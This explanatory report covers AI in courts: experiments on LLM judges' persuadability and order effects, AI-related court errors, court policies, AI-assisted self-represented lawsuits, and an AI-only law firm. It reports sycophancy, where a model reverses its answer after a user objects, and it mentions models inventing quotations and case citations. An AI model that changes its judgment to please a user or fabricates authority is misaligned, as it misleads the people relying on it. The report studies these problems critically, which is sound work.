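| Judge | Stronger advocate wins, average | Stronger advocate wins, most unequal pair | Result changes when the order is reversed | Answer changes after one opposing argument |
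|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning | 61% | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1, more reasoning | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 60% | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 69% | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 70% | 82% | 26% | 93% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 62% | 72% | 35% | 75% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 58% | 82% |

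Reversing the order of the arguments changed GPT-5-nano's decision in 58% of trials, so it was no more consistent than a coin toss. Its win rates alone make it look like the most independent judge, but it probably resisted the stronger advocate because it could not distinguish stronger arguments from weaker ones.

### The order of the arguments

The order test used only the trials between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, where the gap in skill should have made the order matter least. Even so, reversing the order in which the judge read the two sides changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. Some judges favoured one position. Mistral Small, for example, chose the side it read first only 35% of the time. Other judges had no overall preference but still changed many of their decisions when the order was reversed.

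Some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency. When Gemini 3.1 Pro decided the cases without any arguments, it gave its usual answer 92% of the time. Two runs of the same prompt would disagree in roughly 8% to 15% of trials, so its 11% change rate is not good evidence of an order effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, which would produce disagreement in at most 6% of trials, so the order probably explains much of its 18% change rate. Running identical prompts twice with the arguments included would have shown how many of the changes came from inconsistency.

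### Why hearing one side differs from hearing two

Most earlier research on persuading models used a single persuader. Suttle and Lillis compared that setup with their own by having each judge decide the cases without arguments, then giving it one argument, written by GPT-5.1, for the opposite result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1 changed their answers in 7% to 19% of trials, while the other judges changed theirs in 29% to 93%.

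The models that changed most often include GPT-5-nano and Mistral Small, which had seemed fairly firm when they heard both sides. A judge can go along with a single argument without evaluating it, but it has to compare two arguments to side consistently with the better one. Low persuadability in a two-sided case can therefore mean either that a judge has formed its own view or that it has failed to follow the debate. The one-sided test helps distinguish these, and on it only the three leading commercial models look reasonably independent.

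However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 55% of trials, instead of 11%, when the prompt included its earlier answer followed by a user's message with the opposing argument. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users. GPT-5.1 changed its answer less often when the prompt included its earlier one. If a law clerk asks a chatbot for its view and then objects, a change in the chatbot's answer may reflect sycophancy more than the merits of the case.

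### Legal content, style and the number of points

A weak advocate might lose because it misses good legal points or because it presents them badly. If missing points were the only problem, showing it the real lawyers' arguments should close most of the gap. The average gap shrank for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a statistically significant amount.

Suttle and Lillis also matched an advocate against itself, giving only one version the real lawyers' arguments. GPT-4o with the extra material won 56% to 68% of trials, depending on which of four judges decided, and GPT-5.1 won 51% to 59%. The extra material seems to help a little, and to help the weaker advocate more. Judges were also usually easier to sway on American cases than on Irish ones. Suttle and Lillis take this as a hint that content matters, because models should be better at recognising a good legal point in a system they know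 well. But with only five appeals per country, the difference could come from the particular cases. The experiment shows that legal content has some effect, but not how much of the advantage comes from style, so it does not establish whether the winning arguments were sound or merely persuasive.

Two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of a case, and chose the argument more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, barely more than the 90 expected by chance. Both graduates ranked GPT-5.1 first, as the judge models did. The judge models consistently ranked GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did. The models may be responding to something that lawyers don't value, but two graduates who agreed so little are a poor standard.

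Making more points did not reliably help either. The four Qwen judges sided with the advocate who made more points in 55% to 59% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro sided with that advocate in only 43% to 45%, so padding a brief might backfire with a stronger judge. These figures depend on Claude Sonnet 4.5's rough count of the points. When two research assistants counted the points in 50 arguments, they reached the same number for only one.

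### Open to argument, but not to the better advocate

A fair hearing requires a judge to listen to both sides, and listening would be pointless if it could never change the result. But the parties are also entitled to the judge's own decision. Suttle and Lillis quote the legal philosopher Amalia Amaya, who wants judges to avoid both "floppiness and fleetingness" and "rigidity and stubbornness". Suttle and Lillis call the acceptable level of persuadability a political question and do not propose a correct one.

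Part of the answer depends on why an advocate wins. Suppose GPT-5.1 wins for the bookshop owner by pointing out that her email never refused the $6,000, and GPT-4o would have missed this. A judge who follows that argument is using the hearing as intended. But if both advocates would make the point and GPT-5.1 wins only because it writes better, the owner gains an advantage unrelated to her case. A win rate of 73% could reflect either kind of win. The order effects are easier to condemn, because the result of a fair hearing shouldn't depend on whose argument comes first.

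If AI judges can be swayed by better advocacy, a party that can afford a better model is more likely to win. Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, warns that this would at best reproduce an inequality that already exists in courts. The gap between models may be smaller than the gap between lawyers, since price was a poor guide to performance on Legal Research Bench. A tenant with a good, cheap model might then face her landlord's lawyer on more equal terms than she does now. But better-funded parties can also pay for many drafts and for someone to choose among them.

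Skilled lawyers very likely sway human judges too, but the study did not measure this. The split decisions show that judges can disagree after hearing the same lawyers, but not how they would have decided after hearing different ones. Suttle points out that a comparison would require experiments on human judges. He also describes a study by Posner and Saran in which GPT-4o was less influenced by sympathy for a defendant than real judges were, so models may be better at ignoring some irrelevant factors even if they are worse at ignoring others.

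Even if models and judges proved equally easy to persuade, replacing many judges with one model would let a lawyer test a hundred drafts on the model the court uses and file the one that wins most often. Lawyers can't test drafts on the judge who will decide the case. Courts that use the same model would also share its weaknesses, while human weaknesses vary from judge to judge.

These results can't be used to predict outcomes in ordinary cases with a clear answer, where a good judge model should be much harder to persuade. The models are also about a year old, and real briefs are far longer than 300 words. Suttle and Lillis did not assess whether hearing the arguments led to better decisions.

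### Two federal orders withdrawn in 2025

Judges still decide cases in American courts, but their staff already use language models, sometimes without permission. In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out errors. That October, both judges explained the errors after Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked whether AI was involved.

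In New Jersey, a law student interning for Judge Julien Neals used ChatGPT to research an opinion in a securities case, *In re CorMedix*. Neals (2025) wrote that this broke the rules of both his chambers and the student's law school. His chambers' rule had been only verbal, so he put it in writing. In Mississippi, a law clerk for Judge Henry Wingate used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft a temporary restraining order in a lawsuit brought by a teachers' union and others. Wingate (2025) replaced the order three days after issuing it. He now requires a second clerk to review every draft and has staff attach printouts of every cited case to the final version.

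Both judges wrote that an early draft had reached the docket without the usual review. According to Ho and Martin, one judge attributed invented quotations to the defendants and said motions to dismiss had been denied when they had been granted. A lawyer who files a paper with such errors risks a sanction under Rule 11, which does not apply to judges. The parties' lawyers caught the errors in these cases, but a tenant without a lawyer might not have.

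Checking an order against Wingate's printed cases should expose an invented decision or quotation, but it would not show that a model had favoured the better-written brief, because every statement in the order could still be true.

### What courts now allow

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 US federal judges. Of the 112 who replied, more than 60% had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so daily or weekly. The most common use was legal research. About one in three allowed staff to use AI, 20.4% banned it, 17.6% discouraged it without banning it, and 24.1% had no official policy. Judges with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

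The federal courts' interim guidance dates from 31 July 2025, within days of the two withdrawals. According to the Administrative Office of the US Courts (2025), it warns against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI, recommends checking all AI output, and suggests that users consider disclosing AI use. Each of the 94 federal districts sets its own policy, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026).

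England's approach is more centralised. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued in October 2026, allows AI to support judges' decisions but not to replace them. Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that judges may use only approved tools and must verify every output. Pilots have covered summaries, transcripts, chronologies and document analysis.

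Whether judges should use AI for legal research is less settled. The English judiciary's guidance of October 2025 warns them against using it for legal research or analysis, according to Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary*. Yet in June 2026 the government announced a pilot of AI assistants for judges in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases. The assistants' tasks include legal research. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that ministers hope the assistants will save thousands of hours and reduce the backlog of trials. Growing caseloads give civil courts a similar reason to use models.

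These policies assume that a judge can accept help from a model and still decide independently. This may be difficult, because summarizing two briefs requires choosing which points matter. Suttle and Lillis tested decisions rather than summaries, but a small experiment by Ho and Martin suggests that the problem could arise before the decision. They had a model draft questions for judges to ask at an oral argument. The questions covered each issue in about the same proportion as the parties' briefs did, whereas judges often ask about what the parties have avoided. In a separate test, a model acting as an advocate accepted an invented holding in a question and reasoned from it.

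Ho and Martin propose that courts set up a secure system in which judges can compare models before using them in real cases. Judges could use it to repeat parts of this study cheaply. They could give a model the briefs from closed cases several times in each order, then again after another model had rewritten the weaker brief. If the recommended winner often changed, judges would know not to rely on that model in close cases.

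## Self-represented plaintiffs in US federal courts since ChatGPT

American courts have more to read partly because more people now sue without a lawyer. Two 2026 studies measure this increase in federal courts, excluding prisoners, who file many such cases under separate rules.

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, used records of more than 4.5 million cases filed since fiscal 2005. Self-represented cases made up about 11% of the total for nearly two decades. Their share rose from 11.4% in fiscal 2023 to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The yearly number of self-represented cases rose from an average of 23,210 to 41,490.

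In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) analysed about 2.8 million filings since fiscal 2008 and counted only self-represented plaintiffs. Their share averaged 11.33% before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and 16.94% over the almost three years afterwards. It was still climbing at the end of that period and reached 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. The share had been almost flat before the release, then began to rise by about 3 percentage points a year with no clear initial jump, as one might expect if people took up a new tool gradually.

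### Which cases grew

Nearly all of the increase comes from people who start lawsuits. Shah and Levy found that cases with a self-represented plaintiff rose from 19,705 to 39,167 a year, while those with a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896.

They also split 86 types of case into two halves by how often people had gone without a lawyer before ChatGPT. The "simple" half, where this was more common, includes civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination. The "complex" half includes patents, product liability and insurance. The self-represented share rose sharply in the simple half and barely changed in the complex half. Simple cases tend to follow a formula, and the federal courts publish fill-in complaint forms for types that make up 62.8% of them, but for none of the complex cases.

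Measuring the rise in percentage points exaggerates this contrast. If self-representation grew by half everywhere, a share of 20% would rise by 10 points and a share of 4% by only 2. Shah and Levy's docket figures imply that by mid-2025 the number of self-represented cases per court had grown by about 88% in the simple half and 80% in the complex half. More than four fifths of the additional cases were simple ones, because the simple half had far more self-represented cases to begin with.

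Vermont's federal court used to get about 45 self-represented cases a year, but in fiscal 2024 it got 1,121. In nearly all the new cases, plaintiffs asked the court to order the immigration service to decide a delayed application. Applicants had shared instructions online. One widely read Reddit post advised having Microsoft's Copilot write the petition and then paying a lawyer on the freelance site Fiverr $150 to review it. Vermont has too few cases to explain the national rise, and all but six states had more self-represented cases in fiscal 2025 than in any year before ChatGPT.

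### Detecting AI text in complaints

Shah and Levy took 200 random complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-written text. It flagged 1 of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. The share rose from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, the true figure for early 2026 could be from about 13% to 24%.

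The 18% covers all complaints in the sample, including those by lawyers, so it is not the share of self-represented plaintiffs who use AI. The sample comes from CourtListener's archive, which has relatively few complaints by people without a lawyer. If those people use AI more than lawyers do, the share across all complaints filed is higher than 18%.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the accuracy test Shah and Levy cite for Pangram did not include legal text, and that detectors often mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for AI. Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints as AI-written. That result largely answers the first objection but only partly answers the second, because the sample also contained few complaints by people without lawyers.

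Cohen-Sasson used a simpler method, which anyone can inspect, to identify individual complaints that looked AI-written. The study covered 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in two large categories, civil rights and "other statutory" cases. A program ranked each complaint on three features typical of AI prose: sentences of similar length, words that models overuse, and a varied vocabulary. It flagged complaints whose average rank was above the 75th percentile. Because some people have always written like this, the study compared the share of complaints flagged with the share in the years before ChatGPT. The share rose by 13.9 percentage points for complaints in the plaintiff's own format and by 4.3 points for those on court forms, which leave less room for a model's prose.

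The flagged share rose in step with ChatGPT's user numbers, but almost anything that grew steadily over those years would have done the same. The rise in complaints where all three features were high, from 2.08% before ChatGPT to 8.31% afterwards, is better evidence of AI use. The method misses people who used a model for research but wrote the complaint themselves. By a rough calculation, a fifth or more of the flagged complaints would have been flagged without any AI.

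State courts hear most American cases, and AI may be more common there than in federal courts. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports on a Stanford study that found signs of AI writing in more than a third of the civil lawsuits filed in two California counties in 2026, excluding debt collection cases.

### Did AI cause the rise?

Neither study can prove that ChatGPT led more people to sue without a lawyer. Everyone got access to it at the same time, so the studies have no comparison group of courts or people without it. AI text in a complaint doesn't prove this either, because the plaintiff might have sued anyway. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts said in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that nobody has shown whether AI drives litigation that would not otherwise have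 come to court.

Georgetown Law offers two other explanations. Household debt had reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who cannot pay their credit card bills cannot afford a lawyer. The federal government also cut back its enforcement in 2025, so people it might once have protected may have had to sue for themselves. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped or weakened 42 actions, and the Justice Department's civil rights division froze new cases and lost 70% of its lawyers.

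Hardship and the cuts in enforcement could each plausibly explain part of the increase. But people in debt are mostly defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants fell. Hardship could still lead some people to sue, for example to stop a foreclosure. The cuts in enforcement came too late to explain fiscal 2024, which ended in September 2024. Self-represented cases that year were already 36% above their old average. Self-represented filings also rose less in earlier hard times. Georgetown Law puts the rise between 2008 and 2012 at 42%, and Tashea cites nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013. The increase to fiscal 2025 was 79%. AI probably explains much of that, though nobody has measured how much.

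Most of the new self-represented plaintiffs seem to be people who would not otherwise have sued in federal court, rather than people who would have hired lawyers. Cohen-Sasson found that self-represented plaintiffs filed 2,271 more cases per quarter after ChatGPT's release, while represented filings fell by 1,017. If that whole decline came from people who represented themselves instead of hiring lawyers, they would account for 45% of the increase. The true share is probably lower, because the decline in one of the two categories studied most closely began before ChatGPT.

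### How much work this makes for courts

The total number of cases filed per quarter has risen by an average of 1,254, or 3.5%, since ChatGPT was released. Self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 4,152 cases per quarter before the release and 6,423 after it, while filings by represented plaintiffs fell from 31,654 to 30,637.

The larger change is in what happens inside each case. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, such as motions, replies and orders, during a case's first 180 days. They had complete data for 54 of the 94 federal districts. Between late 2022 and mid-2025, the total from self-represented cases averaged 64% above its earlier level, and by the second quarter of 2025 it was 158% above. It is easy to misreport the 64% as growth in lawsuits, but it combines more cases with more activity in each. Entries per self-represented case rose from 16.9 to 23.3, or 38%, so the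 figure for mid-2025 breaks down as

2.58 ≈ 1.38 × 1.87

which means 38% more entries per case and 87% more cases.

Entries per case also rose in cases with lawyers. Multiplying Cohen-Sasson's case counts by Shah and Levy's entries per case gives a rough estimate of the courts' total workload.

| | Cases per quarter, before and after ChatGPT | Entries per case, before ChatGPT and in mid-2025 | Total entries, before and after |
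|---|---|---|---|
| Self-represented | 4,152 → 6,423 | 16.9 → 23.3 | 70,000 → 150,000 |
| Represented | 31,654 → 30,637 | 18.2 → 22.5 | 576,000 → 689,000 |

The total rises by about 30%, and nearly three fifths of the increase comes from cases with lawyers. Shah and Levy suggest that lawyers are also using AI to write more. The estimate mixes two samples and pairs average case counts with docket figures from a single quarter, so it shows only rough proportions, but it suggests that it is unfair to blame the increase on people without lawyers.

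Docket entries are also an imperfect measure of a court's work. Judges must read self-represented filings generously and often explain procedure that a lawyer would otherwise explain. If a self-represented case took three times as much court time as other cases, the change in case numbers alone would add 13% to the workload instead of 3.5%.

The federal courts have kept up so far, and the share of self-represented cases that end within 180 days is about what it was before the pandemic. That may not last. Focal News' *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026) reports that a senior judge expects the district's civil filings to double in 2026, because of both immigration detention petitions and AI-assisted lawsuits.

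### Are the new cases weaker?

Shah and Levy found little sign of an increase in weak cases, which one would expect if filing became easier. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before ChatGPT and 63% after. Settlements rose from 20% to 23%, and outright losses fell from 19% to 13%. Self-represented parties won less than 1% of these cases in both periods.

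Cohen-Sasson's results look worse for AI. Flagged complaints had a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.40 for the others, yet judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the unflagged ones. More of the flagged cases also ended before the defendant had answered, 47.8% compared with 39.0%.

These findings conflict much less than they seem to, because the studies compare different things. Shah and Levy compare all self-represented cases before and after ChatGPT. Cohen-Sasson compares two groups of recent complaints in two categories. Flagged complaints made up about 17.5% of the closed cases in that comparison (406 of 2,317). If they are 7.5 points more likely to fail, they raise the overall dismissal rate by only

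0.175 × 7.5 ≈ 1.3 points

and a change that small would be hard to see in Shah and Levy's data.

The 7.5-point difference may also be too high. AI use grew quickly, so flagged complaints are on average more recent than unflagged ones and have had less time to finish. Cases that end early are often dismissed, while slower ones may still settle or go to judgment. Counting only closed cases therefore makes the newer group look worse. Shah and Levy avoid this problem by comparing only cases that have all had the same 180 days to end, though this leaves out slower cases. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that many recent cases are still open.

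There is no evidence that AI helps or hurts plaintiffs' chances of winning a judgment. Plaintiffs won 6.4% of the judgments in flagged cases and 8.4% in the others, but the first figure is 3 wins out of 47, so one more win would have closed the gap.

Cohen-Sasson suggests several possible reasons why AI-written complaints fail more often, if they do. Federal judges look for specific facts that make a claim plausible, and a model can add citations more easily than facts the plaintiff never mentioned. The effort of writing a complaint also used to discourage some people with weak claims, and a chatbot that agrees with its user may encourage them. The study can't separate these explanations, which matters because a chatbot that asked better questions could fix a missing fact but not a hopeless claim.

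### Entering court, being heard and winning

Cohen-Sasson concludes that AI has widened "access to drafting" without widening access to a remedy. The first part is well supported, since more people are getting into court and many are new to it. In 79.4% of flagged complaints, the plaintiff's name had not appeared earlier in the sample, compared with 70.2% of other complaints, so a few habitual litigants can't account for most AI use.

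Most of the new plaintiffs are not among the poorest. People who cannot afford the $405 filing fee can ask the court to waive it, and the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. The number with a waiver still rose, from roughly 1,760 to 2,310 per quarter, because there were many more plaintiffs overall. AI may be helping poor people file lawsuits, but helping others more.

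Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, wanted to sue four universities for racial discrimination after they rejected his son. He told Law360 Pulse that he approached about 80 lawyers and organisations and none would take the cases. Some did not want to fight such well-funded opponents, and others feared threats. He and his son used AI to draft the complaints and filed them in early 2025. Zhong, who speaks English as a second language and has no legal training, called AI "a game changer". He uses it to summarise long briefs and look for errors in the other side's filings, and he used it to write his reply when opposing lawyers threatened to make him pay their fees. He has since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the lawsuits.

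That means a court will consider part of his claim, though it is not a final win. Being heard has some value even to people who eventually lose, and they get more of a hearing when the judge can work out what they are claiming. AI may help with that. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (Kim, 2026) reports that Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, reads stacks of filings by people without lawyers. She often finds their arguments clearer when AI has helped, despite some errors, according to the Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling*. This is one judge's impression, but dismissal rates don't measure how well judges understand the claims they reject.

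Getting a remedy has always been harder. The ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* cites a study in which self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017. But judgments are a poor measure of remedies, because many successful plaintiffs settle. In Shah and Levy's data, self-represented cases that settled within 180 days rose from about 390 per quarter to more than 900. If most of those settlements paid something, several hundred more people per quarter are getting a remedy. The court records don't include the amounts, so some settlements may have been worth very little. Even so, the increase makes Cohen-Sasson's conclusion about remedies look too pessimistic.

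Individual results vary. Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026) describes Amr Abouelmagd, who used ChatGPT in a child-custody dispute with his ex-wife and got a favourable order from a Supreme Court justice. The order denied an emergency motion, and such motions nearly always fail, so it is weak evidence of the quality of his papers. Matthew Brown defended himself against the Securities and Exchange Commission with a network of models and specialised agents, which is far more elaborate than a chatbot. The court still ruled against him on part of the liability question, according to his own account in Legal Theory Blog's *Brown on Agentic AI and Pro Se Federal Litigation* (2026).

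AI can also harm someone with a good claim. James Tyminski, a defence lawyer in Ohio, told Law360 Pulse about a plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints, which he thinks AI helped to write. The court struck most of them and then dismissed her case. Tyminski believes she would have recovered something with a lawyer. If he is right and she could have found one, relying on a chatbot instead left her worse off, but someone in Zhong's position would otherwise not have sued.

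### What defendants pay

A defendant has to answer even a weak complaint, usually through a lawyer. In *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026), Kristin White, who defends employers, says that cases brought by self-represented plaintiffs cost 10% to 15% more than a typical employment claim. The plaintiffs ask for larger settlements, file more motions and fight harder over evidence. White's firm counted 49% more self-represented employment lawsuits in 2025 than in 2024. Minh Vu, who defends against disability claims, says she has received replies to court filings within an hour. A plaintiff's lawyer would have considered whether each motion was worth the time, but a plaintiff using a chatbot has little reason to.

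In the most expensive example, a man suing two internet companies over single-character web addresses kept filing duplicate motions and using invented citations. The companies' lawyers sought more than $210,000 for the extra work, and the judge ordered him to pay about $66,000. He then filed a 456-page brief in his appeal.

These accounts come from defence lawyers, who see the worst cases and earn more when cases drag on. Not all of the cost is wasted. An employer that illegally fired someone used to pay nothing if that person could not find a lawyer, and making such employers answer claims is part of access to justice. The cost is hardest to defend when the claim is hopeless and the defendant did nothing wrong. We cannot tell from either study how many of the new cases are like this.

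### Employment tribunals in Britain

In Britain, people often bring employment claims without a lawyer, and the tribunals that hear them are much further behind than the US federal courts. In the year to March 2026 they received 50,000 claims by individuals and closed 26,000, according to Workplace Journal's *Employment Tribunal caseload hits record high in 2025/26* (2026). That left 64,000 open, 55% more than a year earlier, and about 70,000 were open by the end of June. Claims took an average of 59.6 weeks to reach an outcome in April, according to an insurer's analysis in Legal Futures' *Employment Tribunal backlogs hit new highs as receipts rise and disposals fall*.

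There is little evidence that AI caused the rise in Employment Tribunal claims, though this is a common explanation, reflected in Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. The official statistics do not measure AI use, according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026). Barry Clarke, who heads the tribunals in England and Wales, said there was no obvious explanation for the increase. Judges think AI may be making claims more complex, but Clarke called that view anecdotal. Susan Walker, his counterpart in Scotland, reported a large volume of letters and emails from people without lawyers, who often use AI.

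The rise in new claims explains only part of the growth in the tribunals' backlog. Over the year, claims rose by 39%, while the number that tribunals closed fell by 12%. Tribunals received 24,000 more claims than they closed. About 14,000 of that gap came from the rise in claims and 3,500 from the fall in closures. The remaining 6,500 or so would have existed without either change, because tribunals were already closing fewer claims than they received. AI could have contributed to the fall in closures too, if longer submissions take longer to read. But the Work Rights Centre, which advises workers, also points to a shortage of judges, less access to legal advice and administrative delays.

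The British figures are therefore weak evidence about AI, but better evidence of what can happen when a system with little spare capacity gets more claims. Workers with strong cases now wait more than a year, partly because people with weak cases are ahead of them. Levy told 404 Media, in *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*, that AI may give more people access to the courts while making the wait longer.

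### What courts have done about the volume

Courts have mostly tried to discourage or limit excessive filings. Strom reports that American judges had fined at least 24 self-represented litigants over AI use by March 2026, more than half of them since December. In Minnesota, Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed one lawsuit, saying that a litigant cannot "dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court". According to TechSpot, he ordered staff to shred anything else another litigant sent. Such an order can stop one person from flooding a court, but it doesn't reduce the load from thousands of people who each file one case.

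British tribunals can limit how much they read in requests for interim relief, an urgent order that can keep a dismissed worker's pay going until the full hearing. The guidance that allows this, in force since 22 June 2026, says AI-written submissions in these requests are often too long or unfocused. The limit seems fairer than punishing individuals, because it applies to everyone, including lawyers, and reduces reading without turning anyone away. However, someone who can't tell which facts matter may cut the important ones. Nobody has published results for the fines, the filing bans or the new guidance.

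The only measure with figures is an AI tool that the Los Angeles Superior Court is working on with Stanford to help staff review documents in debt collection cases. Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) reports preliminary results in which reviewers made 53% fewer errors and took 33% less time with the tool than without it. The tool checks claims that companies file in bulk, so it doesn't reduce the work that self-represented plaintiffs create. But it could give staff more time for those plaintiffs' cases, and it may protect people who never respond to a debt claim.

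Shah and Levy suggest sending more of the simple cases to magistrate judges or specialised procedures, and letting judges use AI for more of their work. Cohen-Sasson recommends training staff and finding better ways to sort incoming cases. Both approaches start after someone has filed. It is easiest to stop a hopeless claim, or add the missing fact to a good one, before filing, when a lawyer would normally give advice and when supervised AI services try to help.

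## A legal aid field study and an AI law firm for small debts

Legal aid lawyers who use a model can check its work before a client relies on it. A regulated AI firm may check only a sample of what its system writes, but a solicitor is still responsible for all of it. Someone who asks a chatbot directly pays little or nothing, but has nobody to check the answer for omissions.

### Legal aid staff with paid tools

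*Generative AI and Legal Aid* (Chien and Kim, 2025) reports what the researchers believe was the first field study of lawyers using generative AI. They surveyed 202 legal aid professionals, then gave 91 people free access to paid tools for up to two months. The tools included ChatGPT-4, Claude 3, CoCounsel and Gavel, according to Law360's *Gen AI Shows Promise — And Peril — For Pro Se Litigants*. A randomly chosen subset also got "concierge support", which included office hours, help with problems and examples of how colleagues were using the tools.

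Participants mostly used the tools for work where a mistake would do limited harm. They summarised documents, wrote first drafts, did preliminary research or confirmed research they had already done, and put legal language into plain terms for clients. By the end, 90% said they were more productive and 75% planned to keep using the tools. But according to Law360's *Study sees promise for gen AI tools in closing justice gap*, only a quarter reported a "medium to high" increase in productivity, so most of the gains were presumably small.

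The 90% figure is weak evidence, because everyone in the study got the tools and the participants judged their own productivity. Users do have some ability to judge this, since students in the 2023 trial with GPT-4 correctly ranked the tasks by how much the model had helped. But a lawyer who overlooks a mistake in a summary will report the time saved and not the mistake, and a productive lawyer's clients don't necessarily do better in court.

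The study gave all participants the AI tools and randomly assigned some of them concierge support as well. Those with support did significantly better on a range of measures, though some of the difference on the survey measures may reflect gratitude for the help. Still, the result is useful to a legal aid office with a small budget, because it suggests that buying subscriptions without helping staff use them wastes part of the money. Before the trial, women, who make up most public interest lawyers, were far less likely than men to use or value the tools, but this difference had disappeared by the end.

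Many legal aid organisations have since started using AI. LawSites' *Legal aid organizations embrace AI at twice the rate of other lawyers* (2025) reports a survey in which 74% of legal aid organisations used it, though Everlaw, which ran the survey, sells software to lawyers.

Faster staff alone can't close the gap. Suppose a legal aid lawyer spends 40% of her time reading and drafting documents, and a model saves her a quarter of that. She gains 10% of her working week and can take on about 11% more clients (1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11). Organisations funded by the Legal Services Corporation turn away nearly half of the eligible people who apply, so they would have to almost double their output to help everyone. This is probably why Chien and Kim expect more from tools that legal aid lawyers design and the public uses directly. Such a tool could help someone without taking up a lawyer's time.

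### How Garfield pursues a debt

The closest thing to that in England is Garfield.Law, a business that the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised in May 2025. It was the first law firm in England and Wales to provide its services purely through AI. Philip Young, a commercial litigator, founded it with the physicist Daniel Long. Young got the idea from his brother-in-law, a plumber who usually wrote off unpaid bills because suing cost too much. Garfield handles debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court.

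Suppose a building company owes a plumber £900. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes how the firm, Garfield, would handle the debt. The plumber uploads the invoice, and the contract if there is one. Garfield checks whether the deadline for suing has passed, advises whether he has a claim, and looks up the company's public records to see whether it can pay. He then chooses between a polite reminder for £2 and a formal letter threatening a claim for £7.50. Before sending either, Garfield asks for any missing information and has him confirm the facts. The letter discloses that an AI system is involved.

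If the company replies that the work was faulty, Garfield asks the plumber for his response and drafts an answer. If the company still doesn't pay, Garfield can file the claim. LawFuel's *SRA Approves UK's First AI-Only Law Firm* gives a launch price of £50 for this. If the company never responds to the claim, Garfield can ask the court for judgment. If the company defends the claim, Garfield can prepare the documents for trial and a written outline of the argument.

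The regulator, the SRA, set limits on Garfield. The system takes no step without the client's approval, and the SRA says it will not be able to propose case law, because models are prone to inventing it. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance. Young planned to read every document at first, then check only samples once he trusted the results. This resembles the American Bar Association's example of a lawyer who tests a tool on a small batch of contracts before relying on it for the rest. It also means that, as the firm grows, some documents will go out without being read by anyone with legal training.

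Keeping case law out prevents the error that got the *Mata* lawyers fined. The restriction matters very little in a typical debt claim, since most of these disputes are about whether someone did the work and what the parties agreed. But it would considerably weaken the tenant's case in the deposit dispute, because her best argument depends on the decision that an email counts as writing. A system without case law could calculate the 30 days correctly and still have no authority for counting her text message as writing.

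### Six hundred claims and one trial

By mid-2026 clients had started more than 600 claims on the platform, and Garfield had "recovered or resolved" more than £500,000 for them, according to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. That is about £830 per claim started. These are the firm's own figures, and a success rate can't be worked out from them, because "resolved" could include outcomes other than full payment and some claims were presumably still open. Creditors can also file small money claims online with the courts themselves, so measuring how much Garfield adds would require comparing its clients with similar creditors who did that.

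The firm's first trial is better documented. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human resources consultant, said a client owed her £7,000. She used Garfield for the letter, the claim, the answer to a counterclaim and four witness statements. She decided not to argue the case herself, so Garfield instructed a junior barrister, Dominic Li, who represented her at a three-hour hearing. The judge awarded her the full amount and dismissed the counterclaim. She paid Garfield about £400, according to PYMNTS's *For $500, an AI Beat 2 Lawyers in UK Court*, which cites the *Financial Times*.

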